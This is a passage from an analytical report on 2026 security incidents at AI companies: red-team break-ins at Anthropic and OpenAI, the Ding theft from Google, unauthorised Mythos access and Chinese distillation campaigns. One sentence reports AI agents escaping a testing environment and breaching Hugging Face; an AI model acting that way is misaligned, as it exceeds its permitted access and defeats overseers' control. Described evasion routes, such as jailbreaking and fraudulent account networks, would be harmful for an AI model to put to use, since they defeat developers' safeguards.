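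Both sides have something to gain from their version. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic wants the breach to look small. The press accounts draw on a *Washington Post* report by journalists who saw a draft of Cathedral's findings. Anthropic's *Security* news page lists no post about the test between 8 October and 2 December. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation and gave the most useful outside opinion. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

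Anthropic's list of what stayed safe is more reassuring about its models than about its know-how. According to 凤凰网, some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. RAND names internal messages as one place where algorithmic insights are found, so the chats would have been a sensible target for someone seeking methods rather than model weights. How much a competitor could have learned from them is not public.

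Hacktron, a small security firm in India, says that on 25 July 2026 it combined two critical flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the firm's write-up. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude model and told reporters that the job took "less than 72 hours", according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

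According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), Hacktron also says it reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws. If so, it got closer to valuable technology than Cathedral did, since Anthropic says its own code was untouched. How serious this was depends on what the repository held, which could be anything from the code for a web page to the methods used to train a model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that there were three attackers, fewer than the ten professionals in RAND's description of a crime syndicate.

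### Reading a successful break-in

A single successful test proves that a route existed on the day. The companies and their suppliers can then close that route, as Anthropic says happened in its case, but they can't learn from the test how many others remain.

It also gives very little information about how often attacks succeed. Researchers who break into OpenAI get headlines, while those who fail usually move on without publicizing it. Cathedral's unsuccessful days are public only because Anthropic mentioned them to defend itself. Without a count of failures, two successes don't give a success rate, and they don't show how often spies or criminals try the same thing. They also don't show that the two companies are unusually careless, since a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems too.

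The rules of these tests make it especially hard to learn how secure model weights are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, researchers must go no further than they need to prove that a flaw exists, and must not download or keep any data they collect. These limits are sensible because they keep outsiders from practising the theft of a frontier model, but they also mean that testers stop once they have proved a flaw. Cathedral gained access to Slack and did not reach the weights, and both facts are therefore weak evidence about whether it could have reached them.

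Payment also affects what testers examine. In one version of its bounty rules, Anthropic offers $100, at its discretion, for certain flaws that other companies have to fix. That gives a freelance researcher little reason to examine third-party business software, which is where Cathedral got in.

Real attackers can also use bribery or planted staff. A state has a strong reason to stay hidden, whereas a researcher who plans to report a flaw anyway has less need to avoid detection. Anthropic deserves some credit for detecting Cathedral within the day, but its monitoring caught only part of the activity, and a careful intelligence service would be harder to spot.

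None of these tests measured how hard it is for an attacker who has broken into a frontier company to reach its unencrypted weights, which is the step that matters most for weight security. Cathedral stopped among the business systems and Hacktron, by its own account, stopped at a code repository. The compression experiment by Brown and colleagues started with an attacker who already had the unencrypted weights.

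## Documented thefts, break-ins and insider cases

No attacker is publicly known to have got as far as Brown and colleagues assumed, inside a frontier company with access to the unencrypted weights. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later this still appears to be true. The cases that came to light in 2026 involved only documents, business systems, source code or unauthorised use of a model, and nobody has shown that a leading company's weights left its control.

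### Leaked weights and quiet victims

The finding fits the leading companies' closely guarded models better than the whole industry, because the weights of other models have got out. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early-access customer and said the leaked copy carried a watermark.

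These leaks became known because somebody published the files. When nobody does, a victim that notices the theft may not disclose it. Early in 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data was stolen and they believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a government. The *New York Times* reported the break-in 15 months later, in July 2024, and until then any count of known break-ins at AI companies would have missed it.

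An empty list is weak evidence that no thefts have happened. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay hidden about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and ten would all stay hidden about 35 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real share of thefts that become public, but RAND's advisers thought it was very small for advanced state attacks. The empty list is therefore better evidence about criminals and leakers than about intelligence services.

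A company also can't report a theft that it has missed, and Google missed a large one for 19 months.

### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his first upload of confidential files to 21 May 2022 and the last of that series to 2 May 2023. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

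Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets in this material. They covered hardware and software for training and running AI models: Google's own AI chips, its systems built around other suppliers' chips, the networking hardware that links them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

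Ding was meanwhile building a second career, according to an account of the trial in The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. A recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which soon offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for running large clusters of AI chips. In November 2023, while still a Google employee, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event held by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. According to a Zhisuan document, the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

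In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the start-up's engineers about Google's internal document library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that once a person had left the job, the rules covered the documents but not the person's knowledge. Google could find 1,255 files in its logs, but it could not find out what Ding might explain in a meeting. RAND raises this problem about departing researchers.

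Google logged file transfers, ran software to detect data leaving its network, limited access from China, and had an alarm for employees whose badge and laptop appeared to be in different places. Ding evaded the monitoring software by pasting text into the Notes app. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the author and folder names the software looked for. The software was recording six million uploads and downloads a day. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge at the office on three days at his request. Google should have been able to detect the mismatch from his laptop's internet address, but did not flag it.

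That month Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about colleagues, so the security team worried that he was about to change jobs and recruit them. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

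The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft. Google detected only a small, late part of it on its own. Evidence of the rest had been in its logs for more than a year, but apparently nobody had checked them.

It is unclear how much the files helped anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the trade secrets or even opened them after uploading them. One of his lawyers told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents. But prosecutors alleged that a product video Ding shared with MiraclePlus actually showed technology built by Google.

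### What the Ding case says about China

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. By February 2025 they had raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which carry longer sentences. To prove espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body under its control. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that they did not have to prove the government sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported.

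A San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after less than three hours of deliberation. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The prosecution had evidence of Ding's contact with the Chinese state. He had applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes that encourage people working abroad to bring their skills to China. In his application he promised to help the country reach an international level in computing infrastructure. He quoted Chinese AI policy to investors and met with Lingang Group, a state-owned company that he said was willing to invest 10 million yuan. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government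 ministry's think tank.

Almost all of this dates from the autumn and winter of 2023, however, after the uploads central to the prosecution's case had ended that spring. Prosecutors argued that a jury could infer a plan going back to May 2022. Chhabria called that inference a "real stretch", and on 20 August he threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence, but the theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in its summary of the ruling.

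The court record supports a theft by an insider who later looked for business with Chinese state bodies. It contains no proof that any of those bodies asked for the documents, paid for them or received them. January's headlines about espionage for China are out of date because that part of the case failed, so the case is not an example of proven state theft.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day. Miller (2026) reports that he must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

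On 19 October the US State Department used a law against significant theft of American trade secrets to impose sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities that carry MiraclePlus's Chinese name. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them. The choice of targets is a little odd, since prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. They said he invented a reference from a Google vice-president and set up an email account in the man's name. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing said it strongly opposed the sanctions.

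### Fake employees and fake experts

Ding was a genuine employee who later stole from the company. A state can also plant agents among a company's job candidates, as in RAND's threat model.

North Korea places remote workers in technology firms mainly for the wages. The Washington Times (2026), citing research by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that North Korean operators use AI-enhanced personas and American front companies to get remote access to these firms, and send the money to the country's weapons programmes. The law firm Steptoe summarises remarks by Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, on how foreign actors in general run such schemes. The applicant often steals an American's identity and gets hired for a remote job. An accomplice in the United States provides a computer or network connection so that the applicant seems to be working from inside the country.

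A worker who wants only a salary still has an employee's access, and his superiors can later decide to use it for something else. In June 2025 American prosecutors alleged that a participant in one of these schemes had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The case is close to what AI companies worry about, but it isn't a theft from a frontier developer, and neither Steptoe nor The Washington Times names a frontier developer that hired a North Korean by mistake.

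Rozhavsky also describes a gentler approach to people whose jobs already give them useful access. A consulting company that exists only online offers them paid work, starting with something harmless such as a research paper, and gradually asks for confidential material. AI helps here too, by writing fluent messages and making the company look real.

*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA419. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of the company's model Claude. From July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, or Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. Its emails invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help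 with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, the group sent malicious files or tried to get the recipient's password.

Proofpoint links the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. This evidence is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an imitator could copy some of it, and the inference from targets depends on a judgement about what Chinese spies want. China has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking.

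The group approached fewer than ten people, at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to know how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology, so the case doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI companies, even though the hackers used an Anthropic employee's name as bait. It does show that the group was prepared to spend months on convincing, personal messages to a few people who know about AI, and the same technique would work on an engineer.

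### CrowdStrike's 58 per cent

Individual cases can't show how common such attacks are, so journalists and officials often quote security companies' statistics. The best-known figure of 2026 comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report*, published on 9 June. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026), China-linked hackers accounted for more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. CrowdStrike names five Chinese groups that target the technology sector more than any other.

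The figure is a share of the intrusions that CrowdStrike attributes to states, so it leaves out ordinary crime and presumably any break-in that CrowdStrike could not assign to a government. Neither eWeek nor The Washington Times gives the total number of these intrusions or the period that the percentage covers, so readers cannot work out how many were linked to China. According to a separate CrowdStrike report, China-linked activity across all industries rose by 38 per cent in 2025.

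"Technology companies" is also a very large category, and only a handful of them are frontier AI developers. CrowdStrike told the press that Chinese groups are stealing AI capabilities that they can't build fast enough themselves. According to eWeek, the evidence is less direct, and the activity appears to be driven by several interests, including intellectual property, AI and access to the victims' customers. A hacker who breaks into a cloud provider to read a customer's email counts towards the 58 per cent, as does one looking for a training method.

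Press reports have sometimes made the numbers sound worse. One of the five groups, which CrowdStrike calls Murky Panda, tried common passwords on many accounts at more than 340 organisations, which does not in itself mean that the group got in. eWeek describes these attempts as attacks on mostly American organisations in many industries, while The Washington Times describes an operation that "impacted" more than 340 American organisations.

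CrowdStrike sells protection against these intrusions, so it gains when customers worry about them. But it sees inside far more company networks than almost any academic or journalist, and its commercial interest gives it no obvious reason to blame China in particular. The finding that China-linked groups are the most active state-linked intruders in the technology sector therefore seems believable. However, the percentage is almost useless as a measure of how often anyone tries to steal strategic AI technology.

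### Mythos, Mercor and the suppliers

The best-known break-in at an AI company in 2026 was the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Nobody has suggested that a government was behind it. Hackers had first obtained data from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models. The leaked data included information about Anthropic's past practices, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

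On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a plan to let a limited number of organisations use it for defence. The same day, members of a private group on the chat platform Discord that collects information about unreleased models guessed the model's web address from what they knew of how Anthropic forms such addresses. The address was apparently not enough to get in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that an employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped the group gain access through a supplier's systems.

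The group then used Mythos regularly for two weeks. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier and had found no sign that its own core systems were affected. It did not claim to have noticed the intruders before the journalists did. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited Bloomberg as saying that the group still had access.

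Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes. The group's demonstration proved that its members could use Mythos, but not what they had done with it during the two weeks. Published accounts of that use rely on little more than the group's own word. The group did not get the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the intrusion by closing the access route.

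David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, concluded that if a random Discord group had gained access to Mythos, China already had too. That is a guess. He argued more convincingly that although Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a few dozen organisations, thousands of people inside them probably had access. Its security therefore depended on the least careful of them. In an earlier, smaller leak, Fortune had learned of Mythos's existence from details that a security lapse left in a publicly accessible database.

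The Mercor breach may matter more than its minor part in the Mythos case suggests, because a hacker who breaks into one supplier of training work may learn what several AI developers are teaching their models. The reporting on Mythos does not make clear how much of this information the hackers obtained, but what leaked helped strangers find a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

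Attackers are also targeting the free software that nearly all programmers build on. According to eWeek, North Korean hackers compromised Axios, a programming package (unrelated to the news site) with about 100 million downloads a week. An unknown attacker infected 350 code repositories on GitHub. Criminal brokers advertised access to 277 technology companies, nearly 30 per cent more than a year earlier. eWeek names no frontier AI developer among the victims, but engineers at AI companies download the same packages as everyone else, so an attacker could get into an AI company without targeting it.

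### Comparing the cases

| Case | Asset | Route | Who noticed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Details of technology in staff discussions | Break-in to the internal forum | OpenAI | About 15 months from telling staff to public disclosure |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Leak after release to approved researchers | Anyone who saw the post | About a week after release |
| Google documents, 2022–23 | Know-how on chips and data centres | Employee copying files through a notes app | Google noticed a small part; an outsider's tip revealed the rest | 19 months from first upload to discovery |
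| Mercor, by April 2026 | Information about Anthropic's practices, perhaps much more | Hackers; details unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Contractor's access and a guessed address | Apparently journalists | 14 days from first use to publication |

The table excludes the July 2026 breaches that AI companies' own agents caused, because no hostile actor was behind them. One example is the break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, described in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

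None of the publicly known methods needed a zero-day or a large budget. The people involved copied files they were allowed to read, used a contractor's access or passed on something they had received legitimately. In RAND's terms, an insider or a patient amateur could have used these methods. Careless thieves are the ones who get caught, though, so these cases don't show that only insiders and amateurs steal from AI companies. Ding advertised Google's technology on a stage and the Mythos group gave a reporter a demonstration, neither of which an intelligence service would have done.

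Suppliers feature repeatedly in these cases. The Mythos group got in through one supplier and was helped by data from another, and Cathedral's testers reached Anthropic's business systems in October through other companies' software. Anthropic's statement that its core systems were unaffected in April may well be right, but it is less reassuring if attackers can also get what they want from a supplier.

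Detection was slow in the two cases with the clearest dates, taking 19 months for Ding and two weeks for the Mythos group. Either would have had time to send out a heavily compressed model, even over a very slow connection. Comparing these cases to the theft of a model is somewhat unfair to the companies, because a huge outgoing file is much easier to notice than some PDFs or a few extra users of a model.

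Google, one of the best-resourced technology companies in the world, discovered Ding's theft 587 days after his first upload. That delay fits the seemingly pessimistic 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection that Brown and colleagues assumed much better than it fits a 1 per cent chance. A thief would go undetected that long more than half the time at the lower rate, but less than once in 300 times at the higher one. The case can't establish the true rate, because Ding wasn't copying files every day and the case is famous partly for how long it went on.

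## Copying models through ordinary access

The people in those cases took things that a company meant to keep to itself. Someone who distils a model instead collects the answers that the company sells. They can do this without breaking in or accessing the weights, so it is much harder to say whether they have stolen anything.

### From answers to a new model

The copier starts with a model of their own, the *student*, and picks a skill it lacks, such as fixing errors in code. They send a stronger model, the *teacher*, a large number of questions that need this skill and record the answers. After discarding the bad answers, they train the student on the remaining question-answer pairs. Training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the recorded answer to each question. With enough varied examples, the student also improves on similar questions the teacher was never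 asked.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced a stricter version of distillation in 2015, in which the student learns the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the words it outputs. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" better describes what companies do today.

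The number of examples can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's model o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model that had 72 billion weights and had already completed its general training.

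A teacher model can also grade answers for use in *reinforcement learning*, in which the model being trained tries many answers and the training favours those that score well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to them. This reasoning is more useful for training than the answers alone because it shows a model how to reason.

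Copying a model this way is cheap. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, lists the model at $50 per million tokens of output, so a billion tokens of answers cost $50,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay critical of the American accusations, says that training an American frontier model costs billions of dollars.

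### What a copy lacks

Distillation works best for skills that show in the answers, such as a coding style or a way of breaking a problem into steps. The copier learns little about skills they never ask about. The answers also don't show how the developer designed the teacher or made it run efficiently. The copier still needs chips to train and run the student. AsiaOne's article describes the result as a smaller, cheaper system that has selected skills but not the teacher's full capabilities.

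An older objection is that a model trained on another model's answers learns to sound like it without becoming as able. *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of reading notes on the dispute, cites a 2023 paper in which Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation barely narrows the gap in ability on unfamiliar tasks. But copiers then mostly collected short chat answers. Written-out reasoning gives a model more to imitate, so the objection probably applies less to today's campaigns.

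Anthropic concludes that copies made this way are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to, and someone collecting answers about coding has no reason to collect refusals. The conclusion is plausible, but it is a prediction, and the student's developer can add safeguards of its own.

### What the companies counted

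An American developer can distil a model from an ordinary account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so developers in China go through resellers. These resellers run large networks of accounts under false pretences and open a new account when Anthropic bans one.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

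| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

That is roughly 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a few weeks, so a single account need not look suspicious. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts were sending tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow request.

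Anthropic attributed the campaigns to these companies using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the most persuasive because Anthropic observed the campaign while it was still running, and the timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

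These are the best figures available, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Separating copying from ordinary use must also have been hard. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Engineers at Chinese AI companies also use Claude to write software, so traces of the same people would appear in ordinary use. Anthropic argues that the structure and volume of the prompts rule out normal use, which seems right for 13 million exchanges but is less obvious for 150,000.

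Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip sales to China and argued in the same post that distillation makes those limits more necessary. That is no reason to think it invented the numbers, but its interpretation of them deserves more suspicion than the numbers themselves.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation early in 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by a writer who wants sanctions against the Chinese companies, reports that Google has also disclosed attempts to extract its models' abilities. Three competitors have reported the same kind of activity, so at least some of it probably happened, even though all three would gain from restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

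### The accusations from Washington

The American government then adopted the accusation. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, using proxy accounts and *jailbreaking* (wording requests to get past a model's restrictions).

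The memo adds little evidence to the companies' reports. It commits the government to sharing information with AI companies and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable, but as The Next Web points out, it is a policy statement with no binding force. Kratsios also conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full performance. Some coverage made the conduct sound like hacking. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, though distillation doesn't require breaking into a network.

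In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, a new model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. He presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports.

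The most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), followed on 8 September. In it, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies that they said had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

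| Company | Period of distillation | Models it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Its own models |

According to the advisory, the companies also went through cloud providers, besides the resellers known in China as "transfer stations", and through services that pass requests on to many models and hide who sent them. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When one route closed, their software automatically switched to another. They also checked the quality of the answers in case the American company had tampered with them.

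### Do the dates fit?

The agencies published their conclusions without the supporting records. Readers can still check the agencies' lists of models against release dates, and the DeepSeek entry doesn't match those dates.

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek can't have trained the original R1 on either. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published later in 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give. The most likely explanation is careless drafting that combined several campaigns. DeepSeek may still have copied American models, but the entry is poor evidence of which ones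 it used to train V3 or R1.

The Moonshot list also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model they found in use, without separating permitted from forbidden copying.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure does omit a great deal, including DeepSeek's earlier research. But ten billion tokens would have cost half a million dollars even at Fable's price, so paying for the answers would have added little to the total. The large missing expense is what the American companies spent on building the teacher models.

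Moonshot's defence also has a problem with dates. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who noted that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that his company had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

But 1 July was Fable's second release. By 10 June, Fortune (2026) was covering reactions to the first launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model on 12 June because of a government order and restored access on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had a few days in June and two weeks in July to use the model, assuming it could get access at all.

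That was too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but distillation wouldn't require it. Developers usually add distilled examples near the end of training, as the Shanghai researchers did with a model that Alibaba had already trained. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers in June and used them in the last weeks before launch. The dates therefore allow for some distillation from Fable, but make it very unlikely that most of K3's abilities came from it. The advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for K3 is possible but unproven.

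### What "awareness" means

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered or controlled the campaign, because a government can know about a campaign and do nothing. A company can also act for purely commercial reasons without officials knowing. The agencies give no evidence of government awareness in the advisory.

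It is also easy to believe that Beijing was aware. By September the American accusations had been in the news for months, and US officials had raised them directly with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The agencies don't explain what Beijing knew in late 2024, which would be more interesting to know.

The government documents in the Reuters investigation encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in Chinese factories, but AsiaOne reports that they contain no instruction to distil American models. This is consistent with a government that promotes distillation and lets companies choose which models to distil. DeepSeek's requests for politically safe answers don't prove that the government directed the copying either, because any company that offers a chatbot in China has to deal with censorship.

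AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The investigation was based on more than 80 academic papers and patents. This is plainly state conduct, but the people involved are not those behind the six companies' campaigns, and the findings don't show that the military asked for those campaigns or received the results.

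Based on the public evidence, the six companies belong with those that act for themselves while officials ignore or approve of what they do. Foreign intelligence services may have further evidence that they have not published.

### The Chinese replies

At the Chengdu meeting, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

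The public replies were sharper. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed them as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Neither ministry addressed the specific figures or accounts, and Xian's joke about K3 does not answer what Anthropic reported in February.

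Beijing also accuses the United States of double standards. In July the commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Fudan University cites the American coding tool Cursor, whose model Composer 2 turned out to be based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Cursor built on weights that Moonshot had published, which is quite different from opening false accounts to reach a model that isn't on sale. The university's better examples are Alpaca and Vicuna, early open models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built using answers from OpenAI's models, which nobody in Washington called a national security threat.

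### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The NSA, CISA and FBI consider distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

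The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows only that the companies considered the answers worth collecting. Billions of tokens is very little next to the trillions used in a large model's main training. Yet the Shanghai researchers considered 10,750 examples enough for a paper, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 14 times as many. A small amount of good material added late in training can matter a lot, so token counts alone can't establish whether the copying was important.

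Just Security, which favours tough measures, concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any particular company. Measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could do that with their own models, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

Independent observers mostly consider the effect moderate. According to a summary by one of his readers, Lambert considers it real but mixed, thinks DeepSeek's use was negligible, and expects limits on chips to matter more than policing model outputs. Interconnected, a separate newsletter, predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

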